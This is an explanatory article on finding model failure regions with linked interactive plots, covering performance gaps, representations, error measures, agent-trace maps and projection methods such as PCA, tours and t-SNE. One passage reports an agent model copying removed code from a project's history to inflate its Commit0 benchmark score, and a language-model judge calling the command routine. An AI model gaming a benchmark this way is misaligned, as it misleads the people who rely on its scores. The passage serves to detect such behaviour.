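# Finding where a learned model fails with interactive plots of its feature space, and what such plots cannot show

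## Background: prediction errors, feature space and linked views

A learned model is a program whose behaviour its makers fitted to example data instead of writing it out as rules. The models discussed here make predictions that someone can check, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which bird is in a photograph, or whether a parcel will arrive on time. Such a model can be right nine times in ten and still be wrong most of the time on one kind of input. Interactive plots are one way to look for that kind of input. An analyst draws the model's errors in several plots at once, marks a group of points in one, and looks at the others to see what the group has in common. Statisticians developed this technique in the 1970s and 1980s to explore tables of measurements, and people who build and audit machine-learning models now use it on images and text as well.

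### Errors and averages

A prediction is an error when it differs from the label, the correct answer for that example. Developers score a model only on held-out data, which are labelled examples set aside before training. This is necessary because, as the *Cross-validation* chapter in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, explains, a model that repeated the labels it saw in training would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful on new inputs. The error rate is the share of held-out examples that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right.

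The error rate is an average, and large groups dominate averages. If a group makes up a fraction $m$ of the data, and the model errs at rate $e_g$ inside the group and $e_r$ on the rest, the overall rate is

$$e = m\,e_g + (1-m)\,e_r .$$

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on how regulators might audit AI systems, gives the example of a system that fails on 15% of cases in one group and 2% of cases elsewhere. If the group makes up one case in a hundred, the overall failure rate is 2.1%. With a limit of 5%, an audit of 400 random cases would pass the system with probability 0.849. An audit of 1,600 cases would be all but certain to pass it, because a larger sample only measures the average more precisely. Certifying the group itself would take 31,200 cases, since so few of them come from the group.

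The effect has turned up in medical models with good overall scores. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), was 0.87. A radiologist who looked through the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

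In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, then searched for groups of similar images on which it had low accuracy. Its accuracy was 5% on one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. Because the test set held 68,496 images, these errors lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Language models have the same problem with rare facts and rare dialects, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), and public leaderboards seldom break scores down far enough to reveal it.

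### Feature space and representations

Finding such a group by eye requires a plot in which similar inputs lie close together. Such a plot is easy to make from a table of records. The following invented table lists six parcels from the held-out data of a model that predicts whether a delivery will be late.

| Parcel | Distance (km) | Weight (kg) | Hour of dispatch | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
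| A | 40 | 1.2 | 9 | on time | on time |
| B | 310 | 3.5 | 14 | late | late |
| C | 55 | 24 | 20 | on time | late |
| D | 290 | 26 | 19 | on time | late |
| E | 60 | 22 | 10 | on time | on time |
| F | 280 | 2.0 | 21 | on time | on time |

The features are distance, weight and hour. Each parcel becomes a point whose coordinates are its feature values, so parcel A is at (40, 1.2, 9), and the space that contains these points is the feature space. *Painting multiple views of complex objects* (McDonald, Stuetzle and Buja, 1990) describes the general case, in which a table of $n$ records with $p$ numerical attributes is a cloud of $n$ points in $p$ dimensions. Here, prediction and outcome determine a point's colour rather than its position, with red, for example, marking points where the two disagree. Parcels C and D are red, and they are the only ones both heavy and dispatched in the evening.

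Photographs and sentences have no such columns. Pixel values work poorly as features because moving a bird a little to the left in a photograph would change nearly all of them and put the photograph far away in the space. Analysts therefore pass the input through a neural network and use a list of numbers that the network computes along the way, called the input's representation or embedding. Training tends to give inputs with similar content similar lists, so points near each other usually have something in common. The network can be the model under test, as when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the numbers from just before its final output. It can also be a separate network, such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions and which Bissoto and colleagues used.

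In the parcel table, one direction is weight, but no single coordinate of a representation stands for "fruity" or "taken at night". An analyst can learn what a neighbourhood contains only by looking at its members or at other information that came with them. The neighbourhoods also need not match the categories people would have chosen. The groups of chest X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues found through a representation did not line up with the patients' sex, age or ethnicity, while their groups of skin lesions did line up with the lesions' colour and size. Since a representation has hundreds of coordinates or more, drawing it requires a projection, a map from many dimensions down to two or three.

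### Regions and the performance gap

A region is a set of similar inputs. An analyst can define it with a rule ("over 20 kg and dispatched after 18:00"), a description in words ("stop signs in snow") or a selection of points in a plot. Many papers use the term "slice" or "subgroup" instead. *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a method for finding such sets automatically. Its two simple examples are photographs of land birds over water, which a model classified as water birds, and pairs of handwritten digits containing a 0 and a 2, for which a model predicted a sum of 0.

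How badly a model does on a region is a matter of comparison. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define the performance gap of a model $f$ on a region $\Phi$ as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

Here $D$ is the set of all comparable held-out examples, $\Phi$ is the part of $D$ that lies in the region, and the bracket is 1 when the prediction $f(x)$ equals the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is the accuracy on $D$ minus the accuracy on $\Phi$. By "comparable" Johnson and colleagues mean examples with the same true label, so they would compare accuracy on photographs of stop signs in snow with accuracy on all photographs of stop signs. They count a region as one of failure when the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$ that the analyst picks beforehand.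 If $\tau$ is 0.2, accuracy in the region must be more than 20 percentage points below the accuracy on $D$.

Suppose the delivery company holds out 1,000 parcels and treats them all as comparable.

| Held-out parcels | Number | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | – |
| Over 20 kg | 150 | 37 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Dispatched after 18:00 | 300 | 50 | 83% | 0.07 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 40% | 0.50 |

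With $\tau = 0.2$, heavy evening parcels clearly count as a region of failure, but heavy parcels as a whole and evening parcels as a whole do not. An analyst who checked one feature at a time would see two mild weaknesses and miss the severe one. Such combinations are a large part of the reason for plotting several features together.

Because $D$ contains the region, the region lowers the average it is compared with. If the region is a fraction $m$ of $D$, the gap equals $(1-m)$ times the difference between the accuracy on the rest of $D$ and the accuracy on the region. This hardly matters for the heavy evening parcels, which are 5% of the data, but for a region that covers half the data, the gap is only half that difference. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) avoids this by comparing the examples that have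 some attribute with the examples of the same class that lack it. Bissoto and colleagues use "performance gap" to mean the accuracy of the best group minus that of the worst, which comes out larger, so gaps from different papers are often not comparable.

### Linked views and brushing

The analyst does not know in advance which rows to put in that second table, but plots can help find them. A screen could show four panels, all drawn from the same 1,000 held-out parcels. The largest is a scatterplot with distance on the horizontal axis and weight on the vertical axis. Each dot is a parcel, red if the prediction was wrong and grey if it was correct. Beside it, two histograms show the hour of dispatch and the day of the week, with the errors again in red. Below is a list of the parcels with everything the company recorded about them.

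The red dots look somewhat denser towards the top of the scatterplot, so the analyst drags a rectangle over every dot above 20 kg. The other three panels update immediately. The two histograms now show only the 150 selected parcels, and the list shrinks to the same 150 rows. Errors are spread evenly across the weekdays, so the day has little to do with them. The hour histogram shows that 30 of the 50 evening parcels are errors, against 7 of the 100 daytime ones. The analyst narrows the selection to the evening bars, which leaves 50 dots in the scatterplot at all distances, and begins to read the list. The analyst may find something there that no axis shows, for instance that most of these parcels are flat-pack furniture.

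Dragging the rectangle is called brushing. The panels are linked views, which are plots of the same examples in which a selection made in one appears in all the others. Ward's *Creating and Manipulating N-Dimensional Brushes* distinguishes brushing, the interactive selection of a subset, from linking, the passing of information between views. The analyst's second step on the parcel screen was an example of conditioning, which means restricting the data to examples that share some value (here, the evening parcels) and then examining their other features.

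A rectangular brush is quick to draw but rarely fits an irregular group of points. A freehand loop fits better, but Fan and Hauser (2018) point out in *Fast and accurate CNN-based brushing in scatterplots* that drawing one interrupts the exploration.

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Apple that turns each text into a representation, projects the representations onto a plane, and shows the resulting map next to histograms and a table. In a demonstration with 196,630 wine reviews, clicking three countries in the histogram of origins reduces the map to 140,732 reviews. The user can then pick out a stray point and read the review.

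### From brushed scatterplots to models drawn among the data

Brushing means selecting a region of a plot by hand. Ward traces the idea to PRIM-9, a system that Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey built in the early 1970s for looking at data with many variables. Becker and Cleveland (1987) named the technique and treated it systematically in *Brushing Scatterplots*, which grew out of their 1984 memorandum at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They used a scatterplot matrix, a grid with one small scatterplot for every pair of variables, and the analyst moved a rectangle over it with a mouse. Points under the rectangle could light up, disappear or show their labels, and the change appeared in every plot at once. Their list of uses already included conditioning on one or two variables.

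McDonald and colleagues used linked plots to analyse a satellite image of the place in Brazil where the muddy Rio Solimões meets the dark Rio Negro. They wanted to know whether the colour of the water at the meeting point was a simple mixture of the two rivers' colours. Each pixel had a position and a brightness in four bands of light. One window plotted the pixels by position and another by brightness in two of the bands. As they swept the brush across the meeting point in the first window, the highlighted points in the second moved along the line between muddy and dark water, as they would if the colours simply mixed. Their workstation responded fast enough for about 2,000 points, whereas Embedding Atlas now draws four million at 60 frames a second on a laptop chip.

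The work described so far did not address model errors. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann (2015) set out a general strategy that is important for finding failures, which is to display the model in the data space. The usual diagnostic plot instead sets a model's errors against its predicted values, both of which the model produces. An analyst can see that some predictions are far off, but not what sort of input they belong to. Wickham and colleagues want the errors shown across the full space of the inputs, where an analyst can check whether the fit is good in some places and poor in others. They also draw the model in this space by scattering many artificial points through it, computing a prediction for each, and colouring the points by the result. For a classifier of Italian wines, this made the decision boundaries visible, including a region for one grape variety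 almost wholly enclosed by the region for another.

To look at more than three dimensions, they combine linked brushing with a tour, a smoothly moving sequence of two-dimensional projections. The R package in *pandemonium* (2026) still uses this pairing. It links a tour to a fixed two-dimensional map of the same points, so that selecting points in either view highlights them in the other.

One limit of drawing the model this way, which Wickham and colleagues mention in passing, is that a model gives a prediction everywhere, including where there are no data. Errors can be measured only at labelled examples, so a region without held-out points shows no errors, just like a region where the model is always right.

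A visible cluster of errors may not mark a real region of failure, and the lack of one does not mean that there is none. Errors may crowd together in one corner of a plot because the model fails there, because most of the examples lie there, or because the projection squeezed unlike inputs into one spot. Even a group of errors that looks coherent to the person studying it is weak evidence of a real failure. When Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe such groups in words, the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether the model did badly on images of that kind. A plot with no cluster is just as hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, lists three explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. The audit's output is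 the same in all three cases.

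## Choosing what to plot: the space, the error measure and the views

Before plotting, the analyst chooses a space to place the examples in, an error measure to colour them by, and other plots to link to the first. Whether a group of errors appears as a cluster depends on these choices, and a poor one can hide a region of failure with no sign on the screen that anything is missing.

### The space

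Raw features, the columns of a table, have names and units, so a selection among them translates directly into a rule that anyone can apply to next month's parcels. *Visual Integration of Data and Model Space in Ensemble Learning* (Schneider, Jäckle and colleagues, 2017) plots one column at a time against the predicted probability. On a set of diabetes tests, this was enough to reveal a cluster of errors among the younger people. However, raw features contain only what somebody thought to record.

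Images and text need a learned representation, and one candidate is the penultimate layer of the model under test. A classifier's final step computes the prediction from this layer, so anything that affects the prediction must be represented there. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which looks for the groups behind performance gaps in medical image classifiers, uses this layer because it holds only information that the final step can use. But training optimizes the network to separate the labels, so an attribute that contributes little to that can shrink to a small part of the representation or vanish from it, even though a person may need that attribute to name the failing group.

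The analyst can also take the coordinates from another network. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use networks such as CLIP that place pictures and phrases in a single space. They argue that training on text brings pictures that people would describe the same way close together, so a domain expert can make sense of the regions and nearby phrases can describe them. *CB-SLICE* argues that such descriptions have no connection to how the model under test reached its predictions, and that the outside network may add its own biases. A plot of CLIP's features groups pictures that CLIP's training made similar, and the model's errors may not follow those groups.

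*CB-SLICE* addresses this by using as coordinates the model's own scores for named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, so each coordinate has a meaning. This works only for concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts and then compute the label from those scores alone. A failure that involves something outside the list of concepts has no axis of its own.

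Even a single language model offers several spaces to plot. Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried to recognise known groups of comments in a toxicity dataset from two representations inside Llama 3.1. One was the raw penultimate layer, and the other came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. Neither representation was better throughout. For comments marked "disagree", a simple linear classifier was more accurate with the sparse features (83% against 81%), but a small neural network was more accurate with the raw layer (86% against 82%).

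### Why merged groups stay merged

Suppose the delivery company records only distance, weight and hour, and its model fails on flat-pack furniture. A flat-pack wardrobe and a box of books that both weigh 24 kg, travel 55 km and leave at 20:00 are then the same point. The model predicts "on time" for both, which is wrong for the wardrobe and right for the books. The plot has a red dot and a grey dot in the same place, so the model seems to be right half the time for no particular reason.

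No later step can repair this. Write $\phi(x)$ for the position of input $x$ in the chosen space. A projection, a cluster assignment and a brush are all functions of that position. If $\phi(a)=\phi(b)$, then $g(\phi(a))=g(\phi(b))$ for every such function $g$, so the two inputs stay together under any zoom, rotation or projection method. The same holds for whole groups. If groups $A$ and $B$ are spread over the space in the same way, then for any selection $S$

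$$P(\phi(x)\in S \mid A)=P(\phi(x)\in S \mid B).$$

Every selection therefore includes about the same share of both groups. If $A$ makes up 6% of the two groups combined, it will make up about 6% of the points the analyst selects from them. Only information that did not pass through $\phi$ can separate the groups, such as a column in a linked histogram or the original photographs. The histogram helps if someone recorded the attribute that matters, and the photographs help if the analyst opens enough of them and notices what they share.

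In real representations the merging is usually partial, but it can be bad enough to hide a failure. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a network that sorted photographs of celebrities into blond and not blond had an accuracy of 95.7% overall but 40.3% on its worst group, blond men, who are 6% of the blond faces. The study clustered the blond faces in the training data by their position in the network's own representation, and then by their position in the representation of BiT, a network pretrained on general photographs. In each case it looked for the cluster that best matched the blond men. Scaled to 1,000 blond faces, 60 of them men, the results are roughly as follows.

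| Space | Men in the best cluster | Women in the best cluster | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own representation | 53 | 324 | 14% |
| BiT | 41 | 3 | 93% |

An analyst who brushed the best cluster in the classifier's own space would see 377 faces, six in seven of them women, and would have little reason to connect the failure with men. In BiT's space, nearly all the faces in the cluster would be men's. The merging also made the failure look milder. Accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7% with the classifier's own clusters and 33.9% with BiT's, while the true figure was 40.3%.

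The classifier's representation did keep some trace of the men, since 14% is more than twice their share of the data. This follows from the prediction being a function of position in the penultimate layer. If two inputs have the same position and the same label, the model is right on both or wrong on both. A group on which the model does badly therefore cannot be spread exactly like a group with the same label on which it does well. It can, however, lie in the same region as other examples that are hard for the model. That may be what happened to the blond men, who ended up among several times as many women.

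The study's full method also retrains the network to do well on every cluster. On the three other datasets (birds against land or water, handwritten digits, and skin lesions), this retraining worked better with clusters from the classifier's own representation than with clusters from BiT. This is probably because the groups in these datasets differ in details that matter for the task but that a general network does not emphasise.

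When a feature space places two inputs together that need different answers, that placement itself causes the failure. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tests chatbots that accept images, many of which use CLIP to turn a picture into numbers. It searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP places very close together (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but that DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, places far apart (below 0.6). From these it built 150 pairs with simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the chatbots, all from 2023, got both questions in a pair right less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

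If the two dogs had exactly the same representation, a chatbot would have to give one answer for both and would be wrong about one of them. On a map of CLIP's representations, these errors would lie among correct answers with no visible pattern, while on a map from DINOv2 the two kinds of picture could separate. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrains CLIP so that it distinguishes more of the pairs, and *VisualScratchpad* (2026) still uses the pairs to study why such models miss fine differences. An analyst who does not know which space to trust can use the same search method, computing two spaces and looking for examples that are neighbours in one and far apart in the other.

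Some spaces place different inputs close together by design. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) positions test questions mainly by which of 18 language models fail them, with a weight of 0.1 on the question's text. A science question and an arithmetic question can then be neighbours because the same models get them wrong. About 87% of the resulting clusters mixed questions from several benchmarks, compared with 40% when Saban used the text alone. Questions that every model fails have identical failure records, so Saban uses the small weight on the text to separate them. Of the 1,253 hard questions, 836 counted as universal failures. A weight of 0.1 may not be the best choice, because 0.3 gave tighter clusters in Saban's own comparison, though it left about a quarter of the questions out of any cluster.

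### The error measure

Each point also needs a value that measures how well the model did on it. In this invented example, the delivery model predicts the chance that a parcel will be late, and predicts "late" if that chance is above 50%. There are four groups of 100 held-out parcels. To keep the arithmetic simple, every parcel in a group gets the same predicted chance. The model predicts "on time" for all 400, so every late parcel is an error.

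| Group | Predicted chance of late | Late, hence wrong | Confidence | Loss | Signed residual | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 5% | 5 | 95% | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Mountain villages | 45% | 45 | 55% | 0.69 | 0 | 40 |
| Heavy, evening | 2% | 30 | 98% | 1.19 | +0.28 | 2 |
| Before a holiday | 40% | 10 | 60% | 0.55 | −0.30 | 8 |

The model gave parcels to the mountain villages a 45% chance of delay, and 45 were late, so its probabilities there were accurate. If colour marks right or wrong, these villages still look worst by a wide margin, but delays there may be hard to predict from the recorded features.

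The loss here is the group's average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. It grows without limit as the model becomes surer of a wrong answer, so the heavy evening parcels now look worst. *Slicing Through Bias* instead ranks groups by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for late, 0 for on time). The paper uses this score because it reflects both how well the predictions separate the classes and whether the probabilities match the observed frequencies. A squared difference cannot exceed 1, and on this score the heavy evening parcels (0.29) are only slightly worse than the mountain villages (0.25).

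The signed residual is the outcome minus the predicted chance. It is the only one of the measures that shows the direction of the error, and the only one that picks out the holiday parcels, for which the model overestimates the risk of delay. However, its average can hide large errors, because the residuals in a region can average zero when the predictions are far too high for half the parcels and far too low for the rest.

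Confidence is the probability a model gives to its predicted label. It can be computed without true labels, so an analyst can plot it for inputs that nobody has checked. In the table, it draws attention to the mountain villages but makes the heavy evening parcels look like the safest group. Disagreement between two models doesn't require true labels either, but it can also miss errors, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. If true labels are available, it is more informative to compare the models' accuracy region by region, as Uber does in its Manifold tool.

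Using two measures together avoids some of these traps. Schneider and colleagues outline the misclassified points in white and position every point by its predicted probability, which separates high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones. The diabetes errors were high-confidence. On a dataset of personal incomes, the errors among people earning over $50,000 a year were mostly low-confidence, and Schneider and colleagues considered these easier to fix by adding models to the combination.

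*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) plots only images of one class, coloured by the model's confidence in that class. Because all the images have the same true label, low confidence points to likely errors. The images came from the training data, on which networks usually make few mistakes. Confidence can still vary there when colouring the images by whether the model was right would make nearly all of them the same colour.

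### What counts as one point

A parcel or a photograph is an obvious unit, but a language model's output can be divided into units in several ways. If each point is a prompt, the map groups errors by topic. Zhang and colleagues use the prompt and the answer together. They asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal. When they asked which way to go from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, it answered "South". Both wrong answers place the colder city further north, a pattern that does not appear in the prompts alone. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) makes each wrong answer a unit. A language model briefly summarizes the weakness behind the answer, and the method sorts the summaries into categories.

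Agents are language models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results, and their records can be hundreds of steps long. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) plot each action as a point. If they used the raw text of the actions, the points would group by software project, because a search for a function in one project looks unlike the same search in another. They therefore have a language model summarize each action in one line on what the agent did and one on why, and compute the representation from that summary. This deliberately merges similar actions from different projects, since the project's name no longer affects a point's position. The reviewer can still click on a point to read the original action.

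The unit also determines what can count as a failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a test of agents that trace faults in software systems, in which 76.0% named a correct cause but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it. A map of final answers would show a correct cause as a success even when the agent had not followed a verified path. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites similar evidence from coding agents, many of whose passing runs succeeded through brittle trial and error. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) maps whole agents, with separate coordinates for single steps and complete runs. An agent's step coordinates depend on how natural each action would be for it in its situation, and its run coordinates on how natural the whole sequence would be from the starting point. Distance estimates are less certain for runs, with an error bound larger by roughly the number of steps.

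Someone or something also has to mark each unit, and for open-ended tasks this is often another language model. For one class of attacks against agents, Saban found that the success rate according to such a judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which attacks actually executed. In a plot coloured by that judge's verdicts, the most conspicuous pattern would have been the judge's own error.

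### The views and the links between them

Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) built ModelTracker at Microsoft. It draws one box per example and places it by the model's score. Confident errors lie far from the decision threshold, and the user can open them directly. This one display replaces several summary charts and a separate tool for reading errors. However, a box's position reflects only the model's output. Two adjacent boxes have similar scores but may have nothing else in common, so the display shows how badly the model did on an example but not which region of the feature space the example belongs to.

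In Embedding Atlas, by contrast, position reflects the content of an example, and the plot shows nothing about errors unless the user loads them as a column. Clicking "wrong" in that column's chart limits every view to the errors, and the user can then look for columns whose distribution changes. The tool also groups and labels dense areas automatically and finds the nearest neighbours of any point, which helps the user check whether an odd error has similar errors near it. It has no side-by-side view for comparing two datasets or model versions. Ren and colleagues suggest instead adding a column for the version and filtering by it.

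The evidence that either design helps is limited. Amershi and colleagues followed machine-learning practitioners for six months and found that they often used ModelTracker in their work on real models. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools and their models performed no worse, which is a weaker result than finding more failures or building better models. Ren and colleagues ran no user study.

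A plot of the data can also be linked to a plot of models. In the tool by Schneider and colleagues, each dot in the first plot is a test example and each dot in the second is a model from a library that can hold hundreds. When the user selects a region of the data, the tool recomputes every model's accuracy on that region alone, so a model that is mediocre overall but good on the selected examples moves in the second plot.

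Several tools from 2026 apply these ideas to agents. Hodoscope projects its summarised actions onto a plane and compares groups of runs, for instance those of different models on one benchmark. For a group $g$ out of $K$, it colours each place $p$ on the map by

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the smoothed density of the group's actions at $p$. Red areas are those where the group's actions are denser than the average of the other groups.

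With this display, Zhong and colleagues found an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that someone has removed from a software project. A red cluster for the model MiniMax-M2.5 contained commands that read the project's history, where the removed code was still available to copy. After the maintainers closed the gap, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. In an earlier, similar case on the benchmark SWE-bench, a language model judged such a command to be "a routine investigation step". The command is routine in most settings, but the comparison between groups made it stand out, and a person who read the action recognised the problem.

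A map that plots each action separately leaves out their order, so a harmless step and the same step in a harmful sequence can share a position. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) keeps the order by drawing each run of a coding agent as a graph. Users can search a large collection of runs, compare successful runs with failed ones, and open any step to read the agent's thoughts, its action and the result. *TraceView* (2026) offers similar graphs for agents that repair programs and lets users label how the steps are related. Such graphs are useful for studying why a run failed, but a map of all actions is better for finding patterns that recur across thousands of runs.

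### Scale, overplotting and response time

Overplotting occurs when points lie on top of each other and the viewer sees only the uppermost. A view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels has 2.56 million pixels, too few to give each of four million points its own, and real data form clusters, which makes the overlap much worse. Suppose 1,000 dots cover the same spot and 50 of them are errors, a rate of 5%. If the software draws the red error dots last, the spot looks like a total failure, and if it draws them first, the grey dots hide them and the spot looks free of errors.

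Transparent dots help, but where they overlap, the colour still depends on the drawing order if ordinary blending is used. Embedding Atlas uses transparency that avoids this, and can also show the density of each category with contour lines. Schneider and colleagues added a heat map to their scatterplot for the same reason and found that clusters of errors became easier to distinguish.

Errors also crowd together wherever most of the examples lie, so a density display should compare them with the correct predictions. Hodoscope's formula can do this, with errors as one group and correct predictions as the other. Each density sums to one over the whole map, so a small group counts as much as a large one. In the SWE-bench data, the suspect model read the project's history in only 79 of its 4,006 actions, but these formed a prominent red cluster that a reviewer could identify within minutes.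 Smoothing can still hide very rare behaviour. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour confined to very few runs may form no visible cluster, and that the contrast weakens when all the groups misbehave equally often.

Speed matters because brushing depends on watching the other plots change as the selection moves. If each update took several seconds, analysts would probably test only the regions they already suspected. Ren and colleagues report that Embedding Atlas draws 25 frames a second with more than ten million points. Density drawing is slower on larger screens, falling from 46 frames a second to 33 with five million points. These figures measure how fast the map redraws as the user moves around it, not whether people notice more at higher frame rates. Schneider and colleagues get fast updates by storing every model's predictions in advance, so the tool only has to combine them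 when the user adds or removes a model. The user can explore any combination of the stored models, but predictions for a new model or test example have to be computed first.

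## Projecting many dimensions onto a plane, and checking the result

A map of photographs or sentences is a projection of their representations onto a plane. Unless the points already lie on a plane, the projection distorts the distances between them, so a clump of red dots on the map may not be a clump in the original space.

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, counted citations of 78 projection methods in 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. The most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. These three methods distort the data in different ways because they work differently.

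### PCA and tours

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the data vary most. It first subtracts each feature's mean. It then finds the direction $w_1$, a vector of length 1, along which the $n$ points spread most widely:

$$w_1=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i)^2 .$$

The second direction, $w_2$, solves the same problem among the directions perpendicular to $w_1$, and the map places each input $x$ at $(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x)$. Each axis is therefore a weighted sum of the original features, and the analyst can look up the coefficients. Units affect the result. Distances in the parcel table run from 40 to 310 km and parcel weights from 1.2 to 26 kg, so the first axis would depend almost entirely on distance unless the analyst rescaled the columns first.

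By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two inputs in the full space equals their squared distance on the PCA map plus their squared distance in the directions the map leaves out. Two dots that are far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but two dots that are close together may still differ greatly in a direction the map omits. Software usually reports the share of the total variance that the two axes account for, which can be small for a representation with several hundred coordinates.

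A tour shows more of the space by moving through many linear projections. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) gives the mathematics. If $X$ is the table of $n$ inputs and $p$ features, the screen at time $t$ shows $Y_t=XA_t$, where $A_t$ is a matrix of $p$ rows and two perpendicular columns of length 1. The software picks a target matrix, moves smoothly towards it, then picks another. In Asimov's grand tour (1985), the targets are random. *dtour* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying tours, describes a guided tour as one where the software chooses targets that score highly on some measure of interest, such as holes or separation between classes.

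*Dynamical projections for the visualization of PDFSense data* (2018) points out that linear projections, unlike nonlinear ones, preserve the shape of the data. In a tour, a viewer can work out a high-dimensional shape by watching its projection change as the plane moves. But the space of possible views is large, since specifying a plane in $p$ dimensions takes $2(p-2)$ numbers, or 12 for eight dimensions and 996 for 500. Analysts therefore usually run PCA first and tour the leading components.

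When there are more dimensions than points, some projection onto a plane will almost always separate any chosen set of points from the rest. A guided tour that searches for a view separating errors from correct predictions will then find one even if the errors have nothing in common.

Linear projections also hide the interior of a cloud of points. If a model fails on inputs in the middle of a ball-shaped cloud and succeeds on those around them, every linear projection plots the errors among correct predictions. *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019) addresses this by combining the grand tour with slices through the data, which show the inside of the cloud.

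### t-SNE step by step

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008). It tries many positions for the dots and keeps those that best reproduce which inputs are near which. The following formulas are in the notation of Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

The algorithm begins by turning distances in the feature space into neighbour probabilities. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$,

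$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

This is the probability of picking $x_j$ when a neighbour of $x_i$ is picked at random, with nearby inputs favoured. Suppose there are only three other inputs, at distances 1, 1 and 3 from $x_i$, and that $\sigma_i=1$. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.607 and 0.011, so the probabilities are 49.5%, 49.5% and just under 1%.

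The user does not set the width $\sigma_i$ directly but chooses a perplexity $\rho$, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count for each point. The algorithm then adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the probabilities equals $\log_2\rho$:

$$-\sum_{j}P_{j|i}\log_2 P_{j|i}=\log_2\rho .$$

If $k$ neighbours were equally likely and all others impossible, the perplexity would be $k$. In the example it is 2.09, because two neighbours have nearly all the probability. A common default perplexity is 30. Because $\sigma_i$ is larger where points are sparse, a loose group and a tight group can take up similar areas on the map.

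Next, the algorithm averages the two directions, $P_{ij}=(P_{i|j}+P_{j|i})/2n$, and defines a matching quantity for the dots $y_i$ on the map:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

Statisticians call the function $1/(1+d^2)$ heavy-tailed because it falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. The bell curve with $\sigma=1$ drops to a hundredth of its peak at distance 3.0, while the heavy-tailed curve does so only at 9.9. Moderately distant pairs therefore end up much further apart on the map. The extra spread is needed because eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane.

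Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much $Q$ differs from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}} .$$

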